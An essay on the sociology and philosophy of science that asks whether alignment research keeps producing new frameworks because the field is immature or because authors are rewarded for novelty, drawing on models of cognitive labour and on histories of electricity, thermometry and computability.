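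People who expect most frameworks to fail also have less reason to read them. One commenter placed fields on a line from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory, and put alignment close to the chemistry end. The commenter thought it almost certain that people would eventually throw out more than 80% of the field's intellectual output, called 80% arguably a best case for a field in this state, and therefore found engaging with alignment work "a deeply unattractive prospect". The 80% is a guess, and the commenter was partly concerned with how much credibility outsiders should give the field. But the same reasoning applies to a researcher deciding whether to spend two months learning someone else's framework. If nobody reads a framework, nobody can extend it, and it is more likely to be forgotten, which seems to confirm that reading it would have been a waste.

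An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if people are deeply uncertain about the existing research agendas, it makes sense to diversify and invent more of them. It praised Refine, an incubator that Shimi started to help researchers create their own agendas rather than just join existing ones. A programme like this gives people money and support for new frameworks because its founder thinks the field needs them. The incentive comes from a belief about the state of the field, so incentives and immaturity are hard to separate as explanations here.

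### Why a community might want to split up

Starting a new framework could be good for the community even if it is a bad bet for the individual. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than building models out of toy parts. Being rational, they all choose crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure. The group would have done better if some of them had built models.

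In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance it would reach with unlimited help and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* people in all, the best number to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

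Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and with unlimited help one method would succeed 60% of the time and the other 30%. If all 20 use the better method, their chance of success is about 59%. By the formula, the best split is roughly 12 on the better method and eight on the other, which raises the chance to about 78%.

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at it. In the example, people leave the crowded method until 15 remain, and the group's chance of success is about 76%. The chemists get most of the way to the best split by pursuing the prize, although none of them intends it. Researchers who start new frameworks for the sake of reputation might therefore still be helping the field, which complicates the complaint about incentives.

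The result depends on the first few people being the most productive. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have enough people. Suppose a framework needs ten people to reach its full potential. By his formula, someone working alone reaches only 2.8% of it. Twenty researchers working alone on 20 equally promising frameworks would together have about half the chance of success of a single fully staffed framework. Two groups of ten would together have more than three times the chance of the 20 lone researchers. Alignment frameworks seem closer to this second case, since it usually takes several people to prove, test and repair a theory.

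Lone researchers in this second case would also have a selfish reason to team up. Two people on one framework reach 10.4% of its potential, so if they share the prize equally, each gets 5.2%, nearly double what each would get alone. They might still work alone because most of the credit goes to a framework's founder, which would be the incentive explanation, or because each thinks their own framework is the most promising.

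Both versions of Kitcher's model also assume that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct and that all scientists judge methods by the same standard. In alignment research, both assumptions often fail. When later modellers allowed for several standards, the usual conclusions about how self-interest divides scientific labour no longer held reliably.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) looks at how diversity changes as scientists learn from one another. If results spread quickly, everyone can drop a good theory after a few unlucky results, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is good. A community can protect itself by limiting the information that reaches each scientist, or by having scientists with extreme beliefs who are slow to change their minds. If it does both, diversity lasts indefinitely and the community fails to converge on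 the truth. Zollman therefore concludes that a community should aim for diversity that eventually ends.

Conceptual alignment work may have both conditions at once. Commenters who complain about it say that researchers read little of each other's work and that many hold strong views about which approaches are hopeless. In Zollman's model, that combination would keep rival frameworks going long after they had stopped being useful. The comparison is loose, because the scientists in his model receive a steady supply of evidence and alignment researchers often don't. But a shortage of evidence makes it even harder for the field to converge.

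These models can't settle how much diversity is right for alignment. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) examines Zollman's claim that less connected communities sometimes do better. Work on such networks suggests that the best level of connection depends on the parameter values a modeller chooses, and a real community usually can't tell which values apply to it. The benefit of temporary diversity appears to depend less on these choices. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) finds that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many research areas, because mavericks stimulate followers to produce more. This supports having some people start new frameworks, but the result also depends on others following them.

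### Thomas Kwa's reading of Kuhn

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks people in the field have misunderstood what a preparadigmatic field should do. Wentworth had written that researchers in such a field need to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and agendas, because that is how a paradigm eventually forms. Kwa replied that a paradigm requires somebody to solve a problem that people with other approaches also consider important, and that it doesn't come from ideas spreading until everyone agrees on some weighted average of them. He suggested asking researchers as different as Soares, Christiano, Leike, Dan Hendrycks and David Bau which problems matter to them, and then trying to solve them with one's own methods.

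Kwa's reading fits Kuhn's text well. Kuhn says that scientists rarely accept a new paradigm unless it seems to resolve an outstanding, generally recognised problem, and that the sciences, unlike many other creative fields, don't value novelty for its own sake. His account explains why people in a young field build from the foundations, but he doesn't recommend announcing another framework as a way for the field to mature.

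A defender of new frameworks could answer that the groups Kwa lists may have no important problem in common, or that a framework needs time to develop before it can solve anything. Kwa accepts the second point, adding in an edit to his comment that people should first develop their frames enough to solve some problems. The shutdown problem is at least a partial counterexample to the first point, since researchers with quite different approaches have worked on it.

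In another comment, Kwa doubts that Kuhn's scheme deserves so much weight. It rests largely on the book's case studies, and Kwa says he would change his mind if shown a study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" measurably and tested the ideas on data since the 1960s. He also thinks alignment differs from physics because people broadly agree on the goal, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and are mainly confused about how to reach it. Because agents are complicated, he expects theories of them to look more like biology than physics. Much of the work would then come after researchers understood the general picture and could communicate with each other, but before they knew the mechanisms well enough to get the properties they wanted.

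Kwa's point about shared ends is only partly convincing. Almost everyone may want a superintelligence that is good for humanity, but that is too vague to check a proposal against, and people disagree as soon as they try to make it precise. His point that alignment has a practical goal is more convincing. Kuhn attributes some of the speed of mature science to researchers' freedom to choose problems they expect to solve. Engineers and many doctors often have to work on a problem because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools. Alignment researchers do too, and they still would if they agreed on definitions.

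### What the explanation leaves out

Missing standards don't explain why authors give old ideas new names. Someone who thinks active inference is fundamentally wrong has a reason to start again, but not to make largely the same claims under the name shard theory, which is what the commenter quoted earlier alleged. Researchers could reinvent an idea unknowingly, because a field without textbooks is hard to search and two people may not recognise the same idea in different vocabularies. An author may also avoid an old term because it carries unwanted assumptions. But none of this explains why someone who knows about the earlier work wouldn't mention it.

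The lack of a paradigm also doesn't force researchers to ignore the literature. Kuhn notes that most electrical experimenters before Franklin read each other's works, even though their theories had only a family resemblance. Alignment researchers could likewise read a rival framework, reject it and say why. If many don't, it is more likely because readers demand little of them, they are short of time, or they expect the work to be obsolete soon. Only the last of these reasons follows fairly directly from the field's immaturity.

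The label could also excuse a lack of progress, because it suggests that a paradigm is on its way, and some problems may never get one. Kuhn's example is the design of a lasting peace, a pressing problem that may not be a puzzle at all because it may have no solution. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* similarly compares hoping to solve alignment to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses the widespread sense that alignment is partly a philosophical and ethical problem. If it is, rival schools might persist indefinitely, as they have in philosophy.

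Supporters of the preparadigmatic explanation could then explain 50 years of new frameworks as easily as five. To avoid this, they would need to say where they expect researchers to extend existing frameworks even before the field has a paradigm. Kuhn expected progress within schools, so one place to look is among people who share a framework. If several people adopt the same framework, accept its definitions and still don't build on each other's results, the lack of a field-wide paradigm can't be the main reason.

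## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

A researcher who starts a new framework instead of extending an existing one may want attention, or may think the existing ones are unsound. Either way, the field gains one more framework. A small model with invented numbers shows why counting frameworks can't reveal the cause.

### A model of one researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher can spend two years either extending someone else's framework or starting a new one. Extending pays

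*p*·*g* + s_E,

where *p* is the chance that the extension succeeds, *g* is how much it would then help the field, and s_E is the attention, status and funding it brings its author. A new framework pays

*q*·*G* + s_N,

where *q*, *G* and s_N are the corresponding chance, gain and social reward. An extension is worth 10 if it succeeds. A new framework is worth 100 but succeeds only one time in 50, so *g* = 10, *G* = 100 and *q* = 0.02. The social reward is 1 for an extension and 5 for a new framework.

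The preparadigmatic explanation is mainly that *p* is low, because the old framework's foundations may be wrong and nobody may be able to check the result. The incentive explanation is that s_E is well below s_N.

A pessimist who puts *p* at 0.1 gets 2 from extending and 7 from starting afresh. An optimist who puts *p* at 0.5 gets 6 from extending and 7 from starting afresh, so both start afresh. Without social rewards, the pessimist would still start afresh, getting 2 rather than 1 from extending, but the optimist would extend, getting 5 rather than 2 from starting afresh.

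Now suppose forum readers and funders begin to reward extensions as much as new frameworks, so that s_E rises to 5. The optimist switches to extending, which now pays 10 against 7. The pessimist still starts afresh, by 7 to 6. Raising *p* to 0.5 and leaving s_E at 1 wouldn't move the pessimist either, since that only puts the pessimist where the optimist began. With changes of this size, the pessimist extends only if both *p* and s_E rise. (A larger change in one would be enough, with s_E above 6 or *p* above 0.6.)

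This makes negative results hard to interpret. If funders started to reward extensions and extensions did not become more common, people might conclude that rewards had never mattered. In a field of pessimists that would be wrong, because rewards would start to matter as soon as the problems became easier to check. A positive result is easier to interpret, because if extensions become more common after a change in rewards alone, then the old rewards were discouraging some researchers from producing them.

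The size of the response to better rewards also helps tell the explanations apart. Suppose 100 researchers have values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising s_E from 1 to 5 lowers the value of *p* above which they extend from 0.6 to 0.2, so the number who extend rises from 40 to 80. If the values run only from 0 to 0.2, nobody extends in either case. A strong response would therefore be some evidence that existing frameworks are sounder than the preparadigmatic explanation implies, or at least that the people who work on them think so.

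That last qualification matters because *p* is the researcher's own estimate. If rewards shape beliefs, as the ACS member argued, a survey could show that researchers everywhere are sincerely pessimistic without showing why. It would be better to get estimates of *p* from people who understand the frameworks and have nothing to gain from either choice, though in a field this small there may not be many.

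### Five comparisons

The most useful evidence comes from cases where rewards change but the problem doesn't, or the reverse. The table gives five comparisons. Continuation funding here means money for a person or group to continue an existing agenda for several years.

| Comparison | Prediction if incentives are the main cause | Prediction if immaturity is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with secure salaries and researchers on short grants | Those with secure salaries extend more | Both start new frameworks about equally often |
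| A checkable problem and an open-ended one on the same platform | Extensions are rare on both | Extensions are common on the checkable problem |
| The same problem on a forum and in a refereed venue | Extensions are more common where referees demand links to earlier work | The venue makes little difference |
| An agenda before and after continuation funding | The group, and perhaps others, build on its results | The group keeps revising its foundations, or gives up |
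| A new framework and the older ones it resembles | It renames old content and says little about the source | It repairs a defect that its author has identified |

Comparing salaried researchers with others tests only some of the incentives, because a secure salary removes the need for the next grant but not the wish to be admired. If salaried researchers start as many frameworks as everyone else, that counts against short grants as the cause, but not against the desire for forum karma.

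The problem itself may shape how researchers behave even when rewards stay the same. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Organization of Scientific Work* starts from the observation that academics often work under similar institutions, norms and incentives yet organise their research very differently from one domain to another. In its model, all academics try to publish as much as possible, yet two distinct patterns of organisation still emerge. So two groups of alignment researchers could behave differently even if they want the same things.

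The comparison of checkable and open-ended problems also depends on somebody doing the checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers on mostly experimental topics, such as human feedback and interpretability. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim. This was a pilot for a larger study, Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%. The measure also seems harsh, because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it was published. Still, a checkable problem may not have been checked, so the comparison should use cases where outsiders have actually tried to confirm or break a result.

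Comparing venues could mislead if both kinds of venue reward novelty, as the complaint about machine learning referees suggests. If extensions of existing frameworks are equally rare in both, that supports the preparadigmatic explanation only if the rewards really differ.

The effects of funding take a long time to appear. The longest chain of extensions found for corrigibility had three links and took eleven years, so a two-year grant that produced no chain would prove very little. It also matters whether the money supports an agenda's founder or pays other people to join. Resolution, discussed in an undated comment in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, may be a case to watch. It is well funded and hiring widely for alignment research, and may mainly want people for directions already scoped out. If so, it would be paying newcomers to extend existing work. The commenter worries that this could be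 too restrictive an environment for the organisation that principled researchers rally around.

Close reading can show whether a new framework repairs an older one or only renames its ideas, without any change in rewards or problems. A reader could translate the new framework's claims into the older vocabulary and see which ones don't translate. Because an ambitious author can always find a defect in a rival's work, the reader would also need to check whether the defect was real, whether the older framework's users agreed that it was serious, and whether the new framework avoids it.

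### How old results look now

In a LessWrong discussion of paradigms in September 2023, one contributor proposed a different sort of test, meant to show whether a consensus about progress tracks reality. It would take the results of a given age that researchers most often count as progress today and check how much progress people thought they represented at an earlier date. Karma and citations could stand in for the earlier opinions. The contributor could think of relatively few cases of progress in alignment, and gave two examples, work on why agents seek power and Armstrong's work on indifference, which the 2015 corrigibility paper used.

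Adding karma to the same test would also provide evidence about incentives. Suppose a panel looks back at 20 conceptual posts from 2017, ten that introduced frameworks and ten that extended them, and judges that five of each were real progress. If the five good frameworks had received twice as much karma as the five good extensions, readers were rewarding novelty beyond its merit. If the two groups had received about the same, that part of the incentive explanation would look weak. The test compares work of equal merit because frameworks might get more karma on average simply by being better than extensions.

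The panel might also disagree. The contributor doubted that even researchers who think alignment is hard agree about what counts as progress. Wide disagreement about results nearly ten years old would support the preparadigmatic explanation, since the field would still lack standards for judging them. It would also make the test of incentives impossible, because nobody could say which posts deserved their karma.

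Raw scores partly reflect how many people were voting at the time, so each post should be ranked against others from the same year. The old votes also affect the panel's judgement, because people remember, cite and build on posts that once did well, while a good extension that got six votes may have been forgotten. The panel should therefore read a random sample of old posts with names and scores removed, rather than work from memory. Even then, panel members would recognise some authors by their well-known vocabulary.

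### Task uncertainty and mutual dependence

The sociologist Richard Whitley described fields by two variables that correspond roughly to the two explanations. Task uncertainty is how hard it is to predict research results and agree on what they mean. Mutual dependence is how much researchers must use colleagues' results and methods to be considered competent, and how much they must persuade colleagues that their problems matter.

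When people call alignment preparadigmatic, they mean something close to high task uncertainty. Whitley noted in 1982 that a field may have standard techniques and still dispute the importance of its results. The shutdown theorems are an example, because their proofs can be checked but their relevance to real systems is uncertain.

Mutual dependence is about rewards, but it isn't the same as wanting approval. A forum author may badly want votes from general readers or money from a funder without needing to satisfy the people who work on rival frameworks. Mutual dependence, in Whitley's sense, would then be low, and the author would lose little by ignoring the rivals.

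*A diachronic study of historiography* (Colavizza, 2018) summarises the sociologist Stephan Fuchs's theory of how competition changes a field, which combines uncertainty and dependence. Low uncertainty with high dependence leads researchers to specialise and accumulate knowledge. High uncertainty with low dependence fragments a field. If both are high, the field is in permanent discovery, and if both are low, it stagnates.

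On this theory, a fragmented field can accumulate results steadily only if its researchers come to depend more on each other and its problems become easier. Strict referees who made alignment researchers answer to each other would, on their own, move the field towards permanent discovery, with plenty of novelty but more attention to what others had found. Easier problems alone would lead to stagnation. It would also take both changes to shift the pessimist's view in the numerical model.

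Colavizza tested the claim that history is fragmenting as a discipline. He took articles published from the 1950s to 2016 in three journals from each of five specialisms, and linked those that cited the same works. He then removed the weaker links step by step and counted the separate groups that remained. Articles became gradually less connected over the decades. When he linked them by similarity of wording instead, the connections held steady, though this evidence is thinner because it covers only 1999 to 2016 and one journal per specialism. He speculates that historians may keep their field together through shared vocabulary and narratives even as their citations diverge.

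The study doesn't show that uncertainty or low dependence caused the drift, because it has no comparison field where these differed. It is mainly useful here as a warning about measurement. A citation count might make alignment look more fragmented than it is if researchers use each other's ideas without citing them. Alignment could also look less fragmented than it is, since two papers can use the word "corrigibility" with different meanings.

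Anyone who uses Whitley's variables here also has to measure uncertainty without counting frameworks. If the evidence for immaturity is that frameworks multiply, then immaturity can't explain why they do. Pfeffer's *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993) reviews indirect measures that avoid this circularity. Researchers who agree on terms spend fewer words defining them, so dissertation abstracts should be shorter in fields with more consensus. Departments in those fields can also arrange courses in longer chains of prerequisites. Across seven fields, a scale built from indicators like these correlated above 0.8 with academics' survey ratings of each field's consensus. For alignment, somebody could measure how much of each post is spent on definitions, or how many steps of required reading a course can contain before the teachers disagree.

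Whitley's scheme has had little testing. Hessels, Franssen and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in Valuation*, describe it as "mainly theoretical, lacking an empirical foundation". *Exploring the social organization of the sciences* (2025) is one attempt to supply data. It uses almost 700,000 publications in which co-authors state who did what, and tries to infer uncertainty and dependence from how teams divide the work. When it was presented, the analysis covered only medicine and had found four patterns of collaboration there. Most forum posts have no such statements and many have one author, so the method wouldn't transfer easily to conceptual alignment work.

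### When popularity fills the gap

The two explanations can also be combined: alignment's problems are poorly posed, so its standards are weak, and because they are weak, the success of work depends on its popularity. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of paradigms argued something similar, saying that without enough empirical pressure, such as having to build things that work, ordinary popularity would badly distort people's judgement of alignment research.

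The participant thought research communities judge their members in a circular way, since a researcher counts as good if other good researchers say so. Google's original ranking method worked similarly, scoring a web page by the links it received from other high-scoring pages. Experiments that regularly prove researchers wrong provide an outside check on these judgments. Without such experiments, two groups that each admire their own members can both continue indefinitely, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell which group's admiration is deserved.

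Pfeffer reviews evidence that this happens in ordinary academic fields. In fields with less consensus, a university's share of grants from the US National Science Foundation depended more on whether it had people on the advisory board, even after allowing for the size and quality of its departments. Membership of a journal's editorial board also had more effect on whose work got published. In fields with more consensus, research productivity had a larger effect on academics' pay. Pfeffer was an author of several of these studies, but other researchers found the same pattern in how journals choose their editors.

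These findings support the idea that weak standards give connections more influence. But neither they nor the forum complaints about celebrity explain why that influence would favour novelty. The combined view still needs a separate reason for that, such as that posts that assume no background are easier to read.

In the numerical model, the combined view means that s_E depends on *p*, because readers can't reward an extension for working if they can't tell whether it works. Suppose s_E is always ten times *p*. Then s_E is 1 for the pessimist, whose *p* is 0.1, and would be 5 if *p* rose to 0.5. A change that made the problem more tractable would raise both *p* and s_E, and the pessimist would switch to extending without any reform of votes or grants.

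If extensions become common on a checkable problem, that would fit both the combined view and the purely preparadigmatic explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need to look at the rewards as well as the number of extensions. The combined view predicts that on checkable problems good extensions earn more karma and an author's fame matters less. The purely preparadigmatic explanation doesn't require either. This comparison would take fairly little work, apart from deciding which problems are checkable.

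Pfeffer also argues that cause and effect run the other way, because consensus depends partly on what a community chooses to value, as well as on the nature of the subject. He thinks organisational research stayed short of consensus partly because its members prized diversity of theory and method. If forum readers prize new frameworks in the same way, their taste could help keep alignment preparadigmatic, which in turn leaves more room for taste. Evidence about timing would then matter more than a snapshot, because it could show whether agreement on a problem came before or after people started rewarding extensions of existing work.

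### Other causes that produce the same pattern

Frameworks might also go without extensions for reasons that have little to do with either explanation.

One possible obstacle is the time it takes to learn somebody else's framework. In the model, the improved reward of 5 for extending gives the optimist a total payoff of 10. Subtracting 4 for months of reading leaves 6, which is less than the 7 for starting afresh, so the optimist starts afresh even though the framework is promising and the rewards are equal. A good textbook would change this without affecting karma or making the problem better posed. If learning is the obstacle, extensions should come mostly from a founder's students and collaborators, who can ask the founder questions. Patronage would produce that pattern too, so a better sign would be a jump in extensions by strangers after someone publishes a clear introduction.

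Researchers may also have different intuitions about which approach will succeed. If the same optimist, with no reading to do, thinks their own idea has a 6% chance of success instead of 2%, a new framework is worth 11 to them, compared with 10 for extending an existing one. If everyone in a field trusted their own hunches slightly too much, each would produce a new framework. But researchers with similar hunches should then extend each other's work, so differing intuitions would not easily explain neglect among researchers who already agree.

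Another possibility is that most of the neglected frameworks are bad and people can tell. A LessWrong commenter suggested that a direction may not be very productive if someone has pursued it for many years without bringing anyone else on board. The commenter expected promising directions to gain momentum gradually and pointed to interpretability and scalable oversight, which several groups were pursuing. Under the preparadigmatic explanation, by contrast, researchers can't tell which frameworks are sound. If the commenter is right, extensions should concentrate on a few frameworks that people of different schools respect, while the rest get none. Fashion could produce the same concentration, though the favored frameworks should then change faster.

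The same commenter thought that some alignment researchers go too far in developing a strategy from scratch. The commenter instead formed an independent view, used it to rule out implausible agendas, and then deferred more to others in choosing among the rest. If mentors tell newcomers to think everything through for themselves without also telling them to defer, newcomers will produce many frameworks simply because they followed advice.

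Poor coordination is harder to rule out. People who dislike the dominant approach may each want to replace it with something different, leaving too few people behind any one replacement to develop it. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* models how scientists influence each other's opinions. In the model, a community's ability to settle a question depends critically on how far its members cooperate, disclose what they know and judge claims regardless of who makes them. The answer they settle on can also depend on the order of events.

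*On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) presents a model that bears more directly on schools of thought. A hundred simulated scientists move around a plane looking for the correct answer, which sits at the center. Evidence pulls each of them towards it, random noise pushes them about, and they adjust their direction to match colleagues whose views are close enough to their own. Stronger evidence produced fewer schools and faster progress, as the preparadigmatic explanation would predict.

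But scientists who listened only to close neighbors also split into schools. Two of the paper's illustrative runs had about equally strong evidence and the same noise. In one, scientists listened to anyone within a distance of 0.3 and converged almost exactly on the answer. In the other, they listened only within 0.03 and stayed in many small clusters, even though they gave more weight to the neighbors they did listen to. Nobody in the model wants credit, votes or money, so schools can form without any reward for novelty. We can't infer from the model how often that happens among real people, and its scientists all work on one question with one answer.

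Agreement doesn't prove progress either. In another run, with much weaker evidence, the scientists reached a consensus far from the truth. Shimi saw the same danger in fixing one definition of alignment too early.

Balietti and colleagues also used the model to test the direction of causation, and found that fragmentation slowed progress but not the reverse. They note that in real fields a third factor could cause both. Scarce funding, for example, might slow research and also make teams less willing to talk to their competitors. The incentive explanation would then be right that money matters, but a taste for novelty would not be a cause of the fragmentation.

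### People choose their own conditions

Another problem with all of these comparisons is that researchers mostly choose where they work, what they work on and where they publish. People who enjoy repairing proofs may pick problems that involve proofs and send the results to a journal, while people who enjoy inventing concepts may pick open-ended problems and post on a forum. The journal would then contain more extensions even if its referees had no influence on what researchers write.

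The effect can be large. Suppose there are 50 builders, who write extensions 80% of the time wherever they publish, and 50 founders, who do so 20% of the time. If 40 builders and ten founders choose the journal and the rest choose the forum, 68% of the journal's papers will be extensions, compared with 32% of the forum's posts. Moving everyone to the journal would not change the total number of extensions.

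Selection affects the other comparisons too. Universities may prefer to give secure posts to candidates whose work already looks cumulative. Funders usually offer continuation money to agendas that seem to be going well, so researchers might have extended those agendas without it. Problems aren't assigned at random either, and a checkable one may attract mathematicians who already have a habit of building on earlier theorems.

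Following the same person from one setting to another helps separate the effect of the setting from that of temperament. If a researcher who wrote five manifestos on a forum starts extending other people's results after taking a university job, fixed temperament can't fully explain the difference. But people also change jobs because their interests have changed. And an author who uses both venues may send the careful extension to the journal and post the bold new idea on the forum, so the comparison could still mislead unless it tracks projects as well as people.

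Changes that researchers didn't choose would give better evidence. The LessWrong discussion of paradigms listed several changes the site might make, such as adjusting how much strong votes count or giving users tokens to redeem for a 10 to 15 hour review of a post. If the site introduced one of these abruptly, and little else changed at the same time, someone could compare what the same authors wrote before and after. Another participant was wary of any official rating, because people would learn to aim at it and others would follow the score instead of judging for themselves.

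A funder could run a better test by choosing at random among applicants it finds hard to rank, then checking whether those who won multi-year grants produced more extensions than those who lost. The two groups should be similar on average at the start. But because so few people work in conceptual alignment, it might take many grant rounds to distinguish a real difference from chance.

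## Did frameworks multiply in young sciences that had no forums or grant cycles?

Older sciences offer a rough substitute for a randomised experiment on alignment researchers. People who studied electricity in 1740 had no forum karma to earn and no short grants to renew. If they produced rival frameworks anyway, those particular rewards aren't necessary for frameworks to multiply. But people in every period have wanted fame and money, so each case also depends on what brought fame and money at the time.

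### Electricity, about 1700 to 1760

Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views about electricity as important experimenters. He sorts the theories into three groups. Some researchers treated attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as basic, explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but had just as much trouble explaining conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction but fitted badly with many cases of attraction and repulsion.

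The fluid theory led to the experiment that settled most of the argument. Some of its supporters tried to bottle the fluid, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar in 1747 with a theory that *Sparks and Lightning* describes as based on accounting. In his theory, electricity is a single fluid that people can move but not create, so whatever one body gains, another must lose. The inside of a charged jar has a surplus and the outside has an equal shortage. Someone who touches both gives the surplus a path across and gets a shock.

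Franklin's main rival, the Abbé Nollet, held that rubbing excites matter already present in a body. According to *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres*, Franklin's theory quickly won wide acceptance, and its success prepared the way for more sophisticated fluid theories. The theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Nollet attacked it in a series of heated letters, but Franklin later wrote that Nollet had lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

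New frameworks kept appearing after that. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version with two fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about it for many years. But they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using the same results. The new framework did little harm to the field's ability to accumulate knowledge.

Historians have since corrected Kuhn's account. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* says that the early electricians had real theories but emphasizes how little those theories had in common. *Francis Hauksbee's theory of electricity* argues that the same strong theoretical considerations guided both Hauksbee's experiments and the even more important work of Dufay. If so, there was continuity between at least two major researchers well before Franklin. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) says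 historians now regard Franklin's ideas as one stage in a long evolution rather than as a revolution.

These corrections weaken the preparadigmatic explanation a little. The early study of electricity did have many frameworks without any forums, as that explanation would predict. But if Dufay could develop Hauksbee's approach at that stage, immaturity alone doesn't stop people from extending each other's work, at least within a school.

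Electricity is also a poor example of a field without rewards for novelty. Nollet once used Leyden jars to shock 180 soldiers at once to entertain the king and his court. Reputation probably also affected which theory won, since the IET's *L'Abbe Nollet's dispute with Benjamin Franklin* attributes the success of the single-fluid theory partly to Franklin's great standing. But a court audience rewards new effects more than new theories. Anyone with a jar could repeat an effect, and every theorist then had to explain it. Rewards for novelty may therefore have done less damage in electricity than they would in a field where the novelties are concepts.

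### Thermometers that disagreed

Someone studying electricity who doubted the Leyden jar's effects could touch one and feel the shock. People who studied heat had a more basic problem, because their thermometers gave different readings and nobody had an independent way to find out which was right.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers marked their thermometers by standards "kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name). The obvious remedy was to find events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water, and mark every thermometer by them. But *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the matter in 1776, even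 the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water.

Researchers already understood that air pressure caused part of the variation in water's boiling point, but the rest was harder to deal with. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the dissolved air out. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Researchers eventually got a more reliable standard by measuring the temperature of the steam above the water, at a stated pressure and in a suitable vessel. They had to learn how to get consistent results from boiling water before they could use it as a fixed point for thermometers.

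Agreement at two fixed points still left everything between them open. A liquid thermometer turns volume into temperature by a rule like

θ = 100 × (*V* − *V*₀) / (*V*₁₀₀ − *V*₀),

where *V* is the volume now, *V*₀ the volume at freezing and *V*₁₀₀ the volume at boiling. Every liquid gives 0 and 100 at the ends, because the rule forces it to. In between, liquids expand unevenly and in different ways. In an example from the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

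To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, someone would have to measure temperature with a thermometer they already trusted. There were at least four possible responses to this problem. One could say that each type of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, pick any one type by convention, pick the type that makes the laws of heat simplest, or insist that there is a true temperature that only one type can measure correctly. All four are respectable philosophical positions, and their supporters could have argued for a very long time.

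In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault got around the argument by asking an easier question, whether thermometers he built to the same design still agreed when he varied a detail that shouldn't matter. Granados Mateo reports that mercury thermometers made with different glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while changing the density of the air in an air thermometer shifted the reading by only about 0.3°C. The glass matters because the bulb expands along with the mercury, and the observer sees only the difference between the two expansions. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the bulb's expansion affects the reading much less.

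Regnault's test needed no prior knowledge of true temperatures. It relied only on the assumption that one object can't have two temperatures at once, so a type of thermometer that gives two readings for it must be unreliable. The test could eliminate candidates but couldn't prove that the survivor was right. According to the NYU notes, Regnault never established that air expands evenly, and his comparisons only went up to about 340°C. Granados Mateo likewise stresses that there was no final proof, and that researchers had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. In later work that built on it, William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines, and his work with James Joule helped connect that scale to real gas thermometers.

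Agreement between different kinds of instrument is more likely to mislead. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, Chang judges that each of the standards Wedgwood's critics preferred was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was some evidence, but several methods can share an error.

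The rewards in this case favoured careful measurement. Regnault had a secure sponsor, the French minister of public works, who had commissioned him to find the numbers that engineers needed to calculate the performance of steam engines. A new theory of heat wouldn't have satisfied the commission. This fits the incentive explanation fairly well. But instrument makers had wanted reliable thermometers since Halley's time, and customers would presumably have paid for them, so demand wasn't enough until somebody thought of a test that didn't depend on the answer.

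Alignment researchers could borrow the test for some of their concepts. Suppose two people apply the same definition of corrigibility to the same simple agent, one describing the agent by its utility function and the other by its choices. If only one of them finds the agent corrigible, the definition is flawed, whatever corrigibility really is. A definition that passed might still be useless, but the test might rule out a few, and running it would take much less time than settling on the right definition.

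### Several definitions of computability

Thermometry took about a century and a half to get from Halley's complaint to Regnault's results. Computation theorists dealt with a similar surplus of frameworks in roughly two years.

The problem came from the mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. To show that there is no such procedure, someone first had to say exactly what a mechanical procedure is. By the end of 1936, mathematicians had at least four answers:

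- Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined functions that one can calculate from a system of equations by fixed rules.
- Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which all computation consists of substituting one expression into another.
- Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
- Emil Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking and unmarking them according to a list of instructions.

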